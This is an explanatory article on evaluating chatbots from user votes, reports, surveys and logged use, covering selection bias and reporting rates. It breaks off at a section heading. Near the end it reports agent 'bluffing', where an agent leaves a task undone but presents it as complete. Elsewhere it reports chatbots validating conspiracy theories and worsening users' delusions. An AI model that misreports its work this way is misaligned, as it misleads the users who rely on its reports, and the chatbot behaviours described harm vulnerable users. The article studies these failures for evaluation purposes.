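# Evaluating AI models with votes and reports from users: the unsolved problems of method

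## How users evaluate AI models, and what a count of reports contains

Developers and researchers evaluate large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, by running them through fixed sets of test questions (benchmarks), often before release. After release, users evaluate the models too. Some vote for one answer over another, or click thumbs up or thumbs down. Others complain to a regulator, write test questions based on their own work, look for flaws in return for money, or share their conversations with researchers.

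Users' votes and reports come from outside the laboratory and can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. But a count of reports is hard to interpret. Two hundred complaints about a chatbot may mean that the chatbot is bad, that many people use it, or that its users complain readily, and it is impossible to tell which from the count alone.

### What each kind of evidence records

The best-known source of votes is Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. This choice, made before the models' names appear, is a pairwise vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the names straight afterwards, and votes from people who already know them do not count towards the rankings. Arena computes the rankings with a statistical model for paired comparisons. Its policy of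 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it is listed. Arena releases data on a portion of the votes, including the prompt, the two models and the outcome, but not the full conversation logs. The outcome alone does not show why the voter preferred one answer or whether the winning answer was correct.

Thumbs come with more context. When a ChatGPT user rates a response, the whole conversation around it may go into training, even if the user has otherwise opted out, as OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains. What the company lacks is any word from the people who did not click, and they are nearly everybody. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, could measure this because they had the complete logs of a coding assistant inside Google. Their random sample of 372 developers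 took about 36,000 turns with it over nine weeks, and rated about 200 of them, or 0.6%. A language model that read the developers' prompts for signs of pleasure or annoyance marked about 7% of the turns as negative, which comes to roughly 2,500. Even if all 200 ratings had been thumbs-down on those very turns, more than nine in ten of the negative messages would have gone without a rating. (The 7% is a rough figure, and a prompt that merely asks for a correction can count towards it.)

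A user report is longer and rarer than a vote. In it, someone affected by an AI system describes a specific experience that they think was harmful or wrong. Gizmodo's *This Was Trauma by Simulation* reproduces complaints about ChatGPT to the US Federal Trade Commission. The complaints give details such as the complainant's state, the month and an age band, followed by a passage of free text. One complainant, from Florida and in their thirties, describes emotional harm from long use of the chatbot. Another, a mother, thinks ChatGPT is making her son's delusions worse and could not find a phone number for the company.

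Researchers collect such accounts too. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 of them. Its form for second-hand accounts has fields for the affected person's age and country, the platform, whether the person called the AI conscious or alive, and whether they withdrew from other people. The platform field offers product names such as ChatGPT and Replika, and one product may run on several models within a year. Reports like these cannot show how many people used the same product without trouble. Public incident databases, which mostly collect news stories, contain even less technical detail. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), they lack activity logs, system details and information about tools.

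Some users write the tests themselves. Weval, a free platform from the Collective Intelligence Project, lets doctors, teachers and others turn what they know into an evaluation. The project's *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* describes a hypothetical physician in Mumbai whose chatbot attributes a patient's joint pain, fatigue and hair loss to malnutrition and poor sanitation, without mentioning the autoimmune conditions she would have considered first. On Weval, she could describe the case and specify what a good answer contains, and the platform would test the most popular models on it. The test would record both the question and the standard for judging answers, which is more than a vote or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down provides. It would not record how often doctors see such patients, or any of the cases the chatbot diagnosed correctly.

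Paid submissions come from people who were deliberately looking for defects. In a bug bounty, a practice from software security, an organisation pays outsiders for each defect that it accepts as real, so accepted defects tend to be well documented. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose standing systems for collecting user reports and acting on them. They observe that bounties usually aim to fix bugs one at a time, and name as a rare exception the "bias bounty" of Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, in which outsiders submit improvements to a trained model for particular groups of people. A list of accepted bugs does not show how much effort went into finding them, and ten bugs from ten hunters is a very different finding from ten bugs from ten thousand hunters.

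The most detailed record is a shared transcript. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studies logs that participants donated. A log contains what both sides wrote, in order, so nobody has to remember what the chatbot wrote. Journalists referred some of the participants after investigating the events behind the logs, which helps establish that the events happened but is a poor way to find typical users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude and found a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality in fewer than one in a thousand. Donated logs can't be used to calculate such a rate because they don't come with a comparable set of ordinary conversations.

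### Four factors behind a count

A report arrives only at the end of a chain. Somebody uses the model, the model fails, the user notices, and the user takes the trouble to report it. As an equation:

**expected reports = uses × incidence × recognition rate × reporting rate**

The denominator is the number of uses from which the reports came. Incidence is the share of those uses in which a given failure occurs, whether or not anyone notices. The recognition rate is the share of failures that users notice as failures, and the reporting rate is the share of noticed failures that they report. Because each rate applies only to what is left after the previous step, multiplying the number of uses by all three rates gives the average number of reports. A real count would vary around that average by chance.

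Here are two models, with invented numbers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Incidence | 1% | 2% |
| *Failures* | *10,000* | *4,000* |
| Recognition rate | 50% | 50% |
| *Noticed failures* | *5,000* | *2,000* |
| Reporting rate | 2% | 10% |
| **Expected reports** | **100** | **200** |
| Reports per 10,000 uses | 1 | 10 |

Model B gets twice as many reports as Model A from a fifth of the uses, so it has ten times as many reports per use. But it fails only twice as often per use. The remaining factor of five arises because B's users report 10% of the failures they notice, while A's users report 2%. Perhaps B has a report button under every answer, while A's users, like the mother in the complaint, cannot find anyone to contact. A has produced 10,000 failures and B 4,000, so a ranking by raw reports puts the two models in the wrong order for total failures.

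Dividing by uses does not solve the problem. For Model B, 200 reports from 200,000 uses fix the product of the other three factors at 0.1%, but many combinations give that product. The incidence could be 0.2%, if users noticed every failure and reported half of them, or 20%, if they noticed one failure in ten and reported one in twenty of those. These incidences differ a hundredfold, and the count gives no reason to prefer either. The count establishes only a minimum incidence of 0.1%, since the rates of noticing and reporting cannot exceed 100%, and even this assumes that every report is true and no two describe the same failure.

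Counts of real incidents have the same problem. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, use a three-factor version of the equation that combines noticing and reporting. They asked how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, US users who sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of mostly news-based cases, had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Using figures that OpenAI had published about ChatGPT, which they extended to other chatbots, they estimated that about 2.4 million conversations went badly in this way in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The total number of conversations on the subject tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million. By these estimates, the share that went badly fell from 60% to a third while the database entries rose sixfold.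 Once Mengesha and colleagues allow for the uncertainty in their estimates, the interpretation that use grew and harm per conversation fell gets a weight of only 58.6%, though the interpretation that the harm rate rose gets just 9.8%.

Self-driving cars allow a firmer check, because California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report each collision within ten days. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared those reports with the monthly incidents in the AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The correlation was 0.123, where 1 means that the two series rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means no linear relation. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for delays in news coverage, did not produce a significant correlation either. User reports might follow failures more closely than news stories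 do, but chatbots have no compulsory record to check them against. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures by AI agents, states that its counts reflect who publishes and do not estimate incidence.

### Measuring the steps one at a time

Epidemiologists have long worked with chains like this. *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* sets out the steps between an illness and an official case: the ill person seeks care, someone submits a specimen, a laboratory tests it and identifies the cause, and health authorities learn the result. Analysts estimate the total number of illnesses by starting from the confirmed cases and applying a multiplier for each step.

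Estimating the multipliers takes a lot of work, as *Nontyphoidal Salmonella Infection, Guangdong Province, China, 2012* shows. A year-long household survey found that 38.6% of people with diarrhoea sought medical care. Hospital records then showed that staff collected samples from 45.3% of the diarrhoea patients and tested 29.9% of the samples. Together, these shares imply that about one episode in 19 led to a laboratory test. One country's shares also can't be used for another. *Relevance of social and structural determinants of health* puts the share of foodborne illnesses in the US that lead to medical care at only 22%. The household survey is the most instructive part for AI evaluation, because it reached people whether or not they had seen a doctor and so provided information that hospital records could not.

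Duplicate reports of the same incident offer a partial way to separate how often problems occur from how readily people report them. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) studied residents' reports about street trees in New York, such as trees that had come down, and proved that this separation is impossible without the duplicates. The first report establishes that the problem exists. The reporting rate is then the number of further reports before an inspector arrives, divided by the time from the first report to the inspector's arrival. Incidents in downtown Manhattan drew reports at three times the rate of comparable ones in Queens.

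But any passer-by can see a fallen tree in the street, whereas a chatbot usually fails in one private conversation. The trick might work for a fault that affects many users at once, such as the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Dai and colleagues recount that users complained online that the update validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew it after about a week.

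So far we have assumed that every report describes a real failure. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, drop that assumption and include reports from people who suffered no harm. When failures are rare, these mistaken reports can be as numerous as the true ones. Model A has 990,000 uses in which nothing went wrong. If one in 10,000 of those led to a mistaken complaint (again an invented figure), that would add 99 reports to the 100 true ones. An analyst therefore needs a baseline, the level of reports or failures to expect anyway, to compare with the level observed.

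The equation also gives the same weight to a wrong date as to advice to stop taking medicine. Severity is how bad a failure is, not how often it happens, so it can't be calculated by multiplying rates.

Selection bias is the error that arises when people who vote or report differ from those who do not, in ways linked to what the analyst wants to measure. It can distort trends as well as single figures. Among Claude conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that the share with at least a moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The model may have changed, people may have come to trust it more, or a different set of users may have started rating conversations.

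## Four views of what user evidence can show

No single method measures all four factors in the equation, and the people who work with user evidence disagree about which to measure. Arena's founders collect very large numbers of votes. Another group wants permanent systems for collecting reports. Survey researchers insist on choosing the participants themselves, and a fourth group would rather read ordinary conversations than wait for users to comment on them.

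### Public voting

The founders' case starts from three weaknesses of benchmarks listed in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). Benchmark questions are not open-ended, though much real use of chatbots is. The questions also stay the same, so they can leak into the training data for new models, and a high score then proves little. Finally, for many complex tasks, nobody can write down a correct answer to mark against.

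Visitors to Arena write their own questions, without suggested prompts, and judge the answers themselves. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over marks out of ten because a large crowd of strangers would not apply a marking scheme consistently, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. A voter who can't decide may keep chatting, or press "tie" or "both are bad". Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

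Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 comparisons from May to December 2024. On a typical day, about 75% of the prompts had no close match on any earlier day, and fewer than 1% closely matched a question in a popular benchmark. Many of the repeats were greetings or trick questions, such as how many r's there are in "strawberry", or came from one person trying the same prompt on several pairs of models. A developer who trained a model on last month's prompts would therefore have seen only a minority of this month's.

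The founders put as much weight on how the site pairs the models. In ordinary life people choose their chatbot, so a difference in satisfaction between two products may come from the products or from the people who chose them. Arena chooses the models and doesn't show voters which ones they are judging, so a voter who loves long answers, or who asks only about tax, cannot direct their questions and votes to a favourite model. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of Arena's votes, adds that a large and changing public judges the same models over many months, and that many of the models are fixed versions. If opinions of a fixed version change, the model itself cannot be the cause.

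To turn votes into a ranking, Chiang and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a score such that

**probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))**

Equal scores give each model a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives the stronger model 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%.

The site shows some pairs of models more often than others. In the 2024 system, these were closely matched models, which need more votes to separate. To stop this from distorting the scores, the calculation divides each vote by the probability of showing that pair. If the site shows one pair ten times as often as another, each vote on the common pair counts a tenth as much. The scores then describe what would happen if all pairings were equally likely. Ranks also account for uncertainty, because a model ranks behind only those rivals whose entire confidence interval lies above its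 own.

By January 2024 Arena had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. By the end of June 2026 it had more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors, according to its chief executive and co-founder, Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*. With this much data, researchers can ask finer questions. The company, called LMArena until January 2026, said in 2025 that it wanted to know which models work best "for whom, in what context, and why that matters". One of its tools produces a separate leaderboard for a particular prompt. Another, called style control, separates the effect of an answer's style and formatting from the rest of its appeal.

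Angelopoulos also compares taking part in Arena to taking part in a democracy, and calls voting "the mechanism that allows us to represent people". He told SiliconANGLE (2026) that to measure the real utility of AI, "we need to put it in the ..."

### Reports as collective evidence

In their position paper on user reports, revised in June 2026, Dai and colleagues argue that a developer cannot learn what to repair from its model's rank on Arena. They want evaluations detailed enough to act on, and they think people who experience a system's failures can supply the detail. They also think those people deserve to be heard. Much research on "democratic" AI gathers public views, before a model is released, on what it should be like. This resembles an election, but citizens in a democracy can also object to what the government does afterwards. Users of a released model usually have no comparable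 way to object together.

In their proposal, aggregated individual reporting, people submit reports about specific experiences with one named system. An administrator combines the reports over time to describe how the system behaves, and acts on certain findings. People can report without being users themselves, so the mother who complained to the Federal Trade Commission about her son's chatbot would qualify.

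One of their examples is a hospital system that uses an AI "scribe" to write up doctors' appointments. Clinicians report its mistakes, attaching the scribe's text and their edits, and software groups similar reports. A single report of a wrong dose would lead only to one correction. But if the groups show, say, that the scribe tends to make mistakes with medicines that patients must take on a schedule, the hospital can tell the company and warn its own staff.

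What an administrator can know and do depends on its relation to the system:

| Administrator | Example | What it knows | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First party: the operator of the system | OpenAI, for ChatGPT | When each update went out; can quickly gather more data | Change the system or withdraw an update |
| Second party: an organisation that uses the system | A hospital with an AI scribe | How its own staff use the product | Set rules for use and press the supplier for changes |
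| Third party: an outsider | A government or a charity | Almost nothing beyond the reports | Apply pressure through the press or the courts |

Dai and colleagues admit that collecting reports has drawbacks whether a company or an outsider does it. A company that collects reports on its own product can ignore the findings or keep them private. An outsider can publish the findings but often depends on grants, and many outside auditors have closed for lack of money.

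To explain why ordinary people might find faults that professional testers miss, Dai and colleagues draw on Shen and others (2021), who coined the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for people on social media noticing an algorithm's faults and discussing them with each other. These amateur auditors use their cultural background and their knowledge of the setting in which they use the system. However, faults that make good posts spread more easily on social media, so a fault that affects a small group in a dull way may never spread.

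A study by DeVos and others (2022) gives a reason to combine the reports. Participants were sometimes unsure whether an algorithm's behaviour was harmful, particularly when they did not know how other people had experienced it. A pattern of loan refusals to financially healthy applicants from one group might show discrimination that a single refusal could not.

One precedent is the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which collects reports of medical problems after vaccination. Its analysts look for problems reported unusually often after a particular vaccine. Doctors first noticed from individual cases that some people developed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. Later analysis of the reports helped show that the raised risk appeared to be confined to younger men. Dai and colleagues think that splitting the reports by age and sex from the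 start would have revealed this sooner.

Dai and colleagues compare three other systems to show how much depends on combining reports. One is the complaint database run by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which built its process around single cases. The bureau forwards each complaint to the bank or lender concerned, which must respond, so individual complainants do get answers. But Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that came from insights in the database as a whole, even though academics who analysed the complaints together found troubling trends that could have supported a collective case.

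Mozilla used its RegretsReporter project to look for a pattern in users' reports. In 2020 and 2021, volunteers installed a browser extension to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. Mozilla found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, some of which broke the site's rules, and that people who did not speak English were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed the algorithm as a result.

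FairFare collects pay data from rideshare drivers to work out how much they earn on average and how much companies underpay them. Drivers used the figures, which also influenced legislation, to organise. In both projects, many people already suspected the answer, but the statistics made it harder for a company to dismiss each story as a one-off. Both projects were narrower than what Dai and colleagues propose, because the organisers had decided in advance what to measure.

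To the best of their knowledge, no public system for AI yet meets their definition in mainstream use. They therefore set out a long list of research questions, of which these are the main ones:

| Stage | Open questions |
|---|---|
| Choosing an administrator | Which arrangement gives the administrator good reason to act? How do reports change when relatives and bystanders can file them too? |
| Collecting reports | Who reports, about what, and why? How does the way people hear of the system affect who uses it? Do rewards lower the quality of reports? Do published summaries lead people to report more of the same? |
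| Combining reports | How can free text enter a statistical analysis? How can analysts allow for groups that report at different rates? How can a method keep up when the system and its uses change? How much rigour is worth the extra data it needs? |
| Acting | What kind of evidence can an outsider use to force a company to act? How can outsiders get a closed system to accept reporting at all? |

Their own projects only partly answer the question about reporting rates. An algorithm for detecting unfair treatment from reports assumes a limit on how much those rates can differ between groups. The scribe study found that clinicians differ in how they give feedback, but did not correct for it.

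### Flaws and adverse events

Some advocates of reporting care less about patterns and more about getting each report to someone who can fix the fault. This is the aim of flaw disclosure, which borrows from how security researchers report software vulnerabilities. Longpre and others proposed such a scheme for AI in 2025, with a standard reporting form and a review of the law. A follow-up, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), defines a flaw as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a system to violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, so a flaw need not have harmed anyone yet.

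Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. Only three of the systems let people report anonymously. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers said that to fix a fault they need to know the model, the version, the location, and whether the person used the website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms ask only for the name of the model, or leave the rest to free text. Researchers who found a flaw in several companies' models had to fill in a separate form for each company. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same weakness.

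They propose a single form with six required fields and up to 30 in all. The first questions are whether harm has already occurred and whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and later questions appear only where they apply. The reporter can then send one machine-readable report to many developers, security agencies and public databases. A developer who can reproduce a flaw from such a report can repair it without knowing how many people it has affected, so on this view the missing denominator matters much less. Dai and colleagues would include much of this process in their own system, but they count disclosure as only the first of its three components.

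Regulators know far less about AI failures than the companies do. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes adverse-event reporting run by or with the government, as already happens with medicines and aircraft. Such reports can reveal harms that nobody had thought of, whereas a regulator designing a test must decide beforehand what to test for. Reports are also cheap to collect, which matters to Gailmard and colleagues, who note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million for 2024, while Amazon alone invested $4 billion in Anthropic.

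After reviewing 11 existing systems, Gailmard and colleagues recommend requiring AI developers to report a short, tightly defined list of severe events and letting users report lesser harms voluntarily. They would start with a narrow range of reports because trivial ones can overwhelm officials, whereas Longpre and colleagues accept reports of every kind of flaw and sort them afterwards.

People also need a reason to report. Pilots who report a mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs with the US aviation regulator, have less to lose than those who stay silent. The system protects people who report from civil liability and from penalties such as the suspension of a flying certificate.

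Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) make much the same recommendation in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested. Gailmard and Spence contributed to both, so the agreement is not independent. Bommasani and colleagues warn that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, and they expect reporting to work best for risks that companies and regulators both want to fix. They describe reporting as a complement to randomised trials and large-scale studies.

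### Designed samples

Survey researchers begin with everyone who could have answered. In a proper random sample, they draw participants from a known population, with known chances of selection, and then follow up with those who do not reply. Arena's voters and the people who write user reports are volunteers, so survey researchers do not consider them a sample.

Collecting more votes does not make the voters representative. The margin of error on a percentage is about 3 points either way for a random sample of 1,000 people and a tenth of a point for a million votes, but it accounts only for chance, not for differences between the voters and everyone else.

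Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of a chatbot's users are programmers. Of the programmers, 70% prefer Model A to Model B, and of the other users 40% do. Model A's support among all users is then

0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 40% = 49%

so Model B is slightly ahead. Now suppose that programmers enjoy comparing models and make up 60% of the volunteers. The same sum gives

0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58%

and Model A wins comfortably. Another million votes from the same kind of crowd would give 58% again, with more decimal places. Blind voting and random pairing would not help either. They make the contest fair to the two models, but the error comes from the mix of voters.

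Pollsters learned this from a public failure in 1936. The *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, received more than two million postal ballots and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt for the presidency, but Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states.

Post-stratification can correct the estimate in the example if the analyst knows which voters are programmers and what share of all users are programmers. It reweights the answers so that each group counts in proportion to its share of all users, which brings Model A back to 49%. But it works only for recorded characteristics, and it assumes that the programmers who volunteered have the same preferences as those who did not.

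Survey researchers would therefore recruit participants, pay them and record who they are. Prolific, a company that finds participants for studies, builds an AI leaderboard using people it recruits. Researchers could also study failures this way, by asking a recruited panel whether a chatbot had given them harmful advice in the past month and whether they had told anyone. The household survey in Guangdong did this for diarrhoea. It is hard to see how else to learn about people who noticed a failure and told no one.

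### Observed use

All of these methods depend on people giving feedback, and the fourth camp thinks that most failures go unreported. The developers at Google rated 0.6% of their turns with the coding assistant. A recruited panel will answer more questions, but people can't report failures they don't notice.

An ordinary conversation leaves a record whether or not the user recognizes or reports a failure. An analyst can take a random sample of these records, score each one against a written rubric, usually with a language model as the judge, and divide the number of failures by the number of conversations. The result doesn't depend on how often users recognize or report failures. In the earlier example, Model B fails in 2% of its uses and users report 0.1%. A random sample of 5,000 uses would contain about 100 failures and lead to about five reports. With an accurate judge, the analyst would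 have twenty times as many cases to study as the reports provide, and would know how many uses they came from.

Observation can start without a list of known failures. Dai and colleagues describe Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude. Clio sorts a batch of conversations into groups of similar ones, and Claude then labels each group. The purpose is to discover kinds of use that nobody had thought to look for, and Dai and colleagues hope reports will do the same. They see the two as complementary, because a report comes from someone who thinks something went wrong, while most conversations in a general log are unremarkable.

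Arena has itself moved towards observation for AI agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing and testing a program. In place of pairwise votes, Arena ranks agents on what happens while people use them. In one week it recorded 160,480 tasks, the largest share of them writing code. The first version of the ranking used five signals, which Arena has since revised:

- whether the user finally clicked approve or disapprove;
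- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaint;
- whether the user accepted the agent's attempt to fix a mistake;
- how many further commands the agent needed to recover after one failed;
- whether the agent tried to use a tool that does not exist.

Users produce the first three signals as they work, mostly without thinking of it as evaluation. The last two come from the computer's records, so they include failures the user never saw. Arena assigns the underlying model at random in each session, as it does for votes. A model's effect on a signal is the average result in its sessions minus the average for an even mix of all the models. The overall ranking averages these effects across the signals.

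These records also revealed a failure that Arena calls "bluffing", in which the agent leaves part of a task undone but presents it as complete. Arena describes bluffing as rarer than openly incomplete work but more consequential. If users believe the agent, they have no reason to complain and might well click approve.

### Where the views part

Each view has its own idea of which part of the equation it can measure:

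| View | What it aims to measure | How |
|---|---|---|
| Public voting | Relative incidence: which of two models more often gives the worse answer | Shows both answers to the same voter and hides the names |
| Collective reports | Incidence, recognition and reporting multiplied together, compared between groups and over time | Combines many reports about one system |
| Designed samples | The reporting rate, and how use varies across the population | Asks people who would not have come forward |
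| Observed use | The number of uses and the incidence | Scores ordinary conversations, whatever the user thought of them |

None of them is meant to measure the recognition rate by itself. Someone with both the conversations and the users' opinions of those conversations could estimate it by checking how many of the failures in the logs the users had noticed.

Six disputes follow from these differences.

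1. Who takes part? Arena relies on a large and varied crowd, and survey researchers answer that a crowd of any size can have the wrong mix.
2. Can users recognise good and bad answers? Votes and reports depend on it. Those who score transcripts put a rubric in the user's place, and then have to defend the rubric.
3. How can reports become rates? A company can count the uses of its own model, but an outside administrator usually has only the reports.
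4. How should anyone measure severity? Gailmard and colleagues would make developers report only severe events, which requires a line between severe and minor. A vote for the better answer leaves no room to say how bad the other one was.
5. Can results be compared across users, tasks and model versions? Many of Arena's models are fixed versions, while a typical report names only a product.
6. What happens when people have reasons to influence the result? A voter may want a favourite to win, a paid reporter may want the money, and a company that collects complaints about its own model decides which of them to publish.

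## Who votes and who reports

Both sides of this dispute accept that volunteers are not typical users. Chiang and colleagues expected Arena's visitors to be mainly "LLM hobbyists and researchers", and Dai and colleagues admit that user reports might be too noisy or too biased to use. Some analysts would still collect all the votes and reports and correct for selection bias afterwards, while survey researchers would rather choose the participants at the start.

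### The people who vote

Everyone who votes on Arena has chosen both to use the site and to vote, according to *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026). Arena's records contain little information about these people. The log of 1.8 million votes that its operators released in August 2024 gives the language of each prompt and a scrambled identifier for each voter, but no age, occupation or country. The identifier comes from the voter's network address, so people in the same office can appear as one voter, and someone who votes at home and at work can appear as two.

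The available data suggest that users are unevenly spread across languages and countries. In the early data that Chiang and colleagues analysed, 77% of conversations were in English. *Search Arena* (2025), which covers models that search the web, reports 11,650 users in 136 countries. Of these users, 18.7% were in the United States, 9.9% in Russia, 5.9% in Germany and 5.5% in China. India was not among the top four, although it has more internet users than the US, Russia and Germany together.

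A voting site's crowd also depends on who promotes the site. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a site with the same blind format run by the French government. About 89% of its prompts are in French, and nearly a third concern science, technology or education, perhaps because schools and universities use it so much. By February 2026 it had more than 300,000 visitors but only about 250,000 votes, so many visitors never voted. A national platform for digital skills was expected to bring in another 1.5 million students during 2026. An influx like that could change the ranking even if the models stayed the same, and Termignon and colleagues advise readers to treat the ranking as indicative.

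A few people also vote far more than the rest. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* reports that the most active 1% of identifiers in Arena's 2023–24 log cast 22% of the votes on pairs of fixed models. The paper studied a rise in the share of voters who rejected both answers, and found that dropping the most active voters hardly changed that rise. The rise was not only due to new voters, since the same identifiers grew harsher over time. Dropping the most active voters might still change the ranking of models.

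An unusual group of voters distorts a ranking only if its members prefer different models from everyone else, and there is some evidence that they do. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied more than 100,000 comparisons on a voting site run by their employer, Scale, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers. Scientists and engineers mostly wanted problems solved, while lawyers wanted documents drafted. They found that profession, as well as topic, affected which models people preferred. If so, an analyst who balanced the topics but ignored the voters' jobs would still get a skewed result.

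### The people who report, and what they report

Far fewer people write reports than vote. The best figures come from a hospital system that knew how many doctors were using its AI scribe. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 50,123 appointments in which 470 physicians used one company's scribe. The physicians had already chosen to use it. They left written comments on 467 appointments, or 0.9%. Only 55 physicians commented, and one of them wrote 151 of the comments, nearly a third.

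Software sorted the comments by subject. After removing groups that had nothing to do with patient safety, Dai and colleagues had 390 comments left. The largest group, with 72, was about wrong names, doses and instructions for medicines. Next came sleep medicine, with 67. A hospital might conclude that the scribe struggles with sleep medicine, but the group appeared to come from a single sleep specialist who commented a lot. (Among the comments removed earlier were 22 that praised the scribe for getting the final "s" right in "restless legs syndrome".)

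Dai and colleagues then tried to correct for this by keeping at most ten comments from each physician, the ten most typical of what that person had written, and sorting the comments again. A group of 13 sleep comments remained. The cap stops one person from writing a third of the evidence, but ten comments on one subject can still make up most of a small group. It also doesn't account for the 415 physicians who wrote no comments. They may have had no problems, or they may have corrected the scribe's mistakes without reporting them.

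How readily people report a failure depends on the type of failure as well as the person. Liu and colleagues estimated that New York residents report hazardous trees at about 3.3 times the rate at which they report illegal damage to trees. They report problems with roots, which are often underground, much more slowly than either. An analyst who counted reports would therefore overestimate the share of problems that are hazardous trees.

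On social media, a failure also needs to make a good post. Dai and colleagues note in their position paper that the fault in the GPT-4o update seemed to affect everybody, and that anyone could produce a funny or alarming example in a minute. Some users wrote absurd prompts to see what the model would praise. Likes and reposts served as a rough count of how many people agreed.

At about the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives who had developed "spiritual delusions" over weeks of talking to ChatGPT. A screenshot cannot show weeks of conversation. These accounts led to long articles in the press, but to no response as quick as the withdrawal of the update. Dai and colleagues suspect this was partly because Reddit and newspapers present individual stories rather than totals, though they accept that a company can reverse an update far more easily than fix a problem that develops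 slowly.

Publicity can raise the number of reports even when the number of failures stays the same. If a newspaper story leads users to report 5% of the failures they notice instead of 1%, the chatbot appears to fail five times as often. Drug-safety researchers call this stimulated reporting. An organised campaign to flood a system with complaints would have the same effect.

Nobody has measured how large this effect is for chatbots, but storms offer a rough parallel. When Tropical Storm Isaias hit New York on 4 August 2020, the parks department received 15,266 requests about trees, compared with about 200 on a normal day. Most of the increase must have been real damage. But residents also became readier to report problems, and reported each one somewhat sooner than Liu and colleagues had predicted from ordinary days. The researchers attributed this to the amount of damage and to the city's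 appeals for reports.

A surge in votes may also bring in different people. When Arena's daily votes rose from about 5,800 to 7,500 in August 2024, the share of voters who rejected both answers also jumped.

A form that asks when the experience happened would help a little. If a news story only reminds people of old grievances, many of the new reports will describe events from before the story. But publicity also leads people to notice failures they would have missed before, and their reports of those failures will have recent dates, as reports of a new fault would.

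### Correcting with weights

Post-stratification, the reweighting that corrected the earlier example of the programmers, follows a simple formula:

**corrected estimate = sum of (group's share of the population × result among that group's volunteers)**

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of its users received harmful medical advice from its chatbot last month, and 1,000 users volunteer an answer.

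| Age | Share of all users | Number of volunteers | Weight of each volunteer | Volunteers who say yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 50% | 700 | 0.71 | 10% |
| 35–54 | 30% | 200 | 1.5 | 20% |
| 55 and over | 20% | 100 | 2 | 30% |

Without weights, 140 of the 1,000 volunteers say yes, or 14%. But the volunteers are too young. People of 55 and over make up 20% of users and only 10% of volunteers, so each of them should count twice. The corrected estimate is

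0.5 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.2 × 30% = 17%

This is correct only if, within each age group, people who received harmful advice were no more likely to volunteer than people who did not. That is hard to believe when the question is about harmful advice. Suppose that in every age group, people who received harmful advice were three times as likely to volunteer. The true shares in the three groups would then be about 3.6%, 7.7% and 12.5%, or 6.6% of all users.

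Weighting by age moved the estimate from 14% to 17%, further from the true figure of 6.6%. The original sample had too few older users, which made the estimate too low, but the urge to complain made it too high. These two errors partly cancelled out until the weighting removed the first one.

Adding more traits, such as education or country, would help only to the extent that the urge to complain varies with them. Two women of the same age, country and education may differ in how readily they complain, and a table of population shares won't show that difference. An analyst can instead assume a limit on how much reporting rates differ between groups, which gives a bound on a group's relative risk (its rate of harm divided by the rate for everyone) rather than an estimate.

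### Prolific's recruited sample

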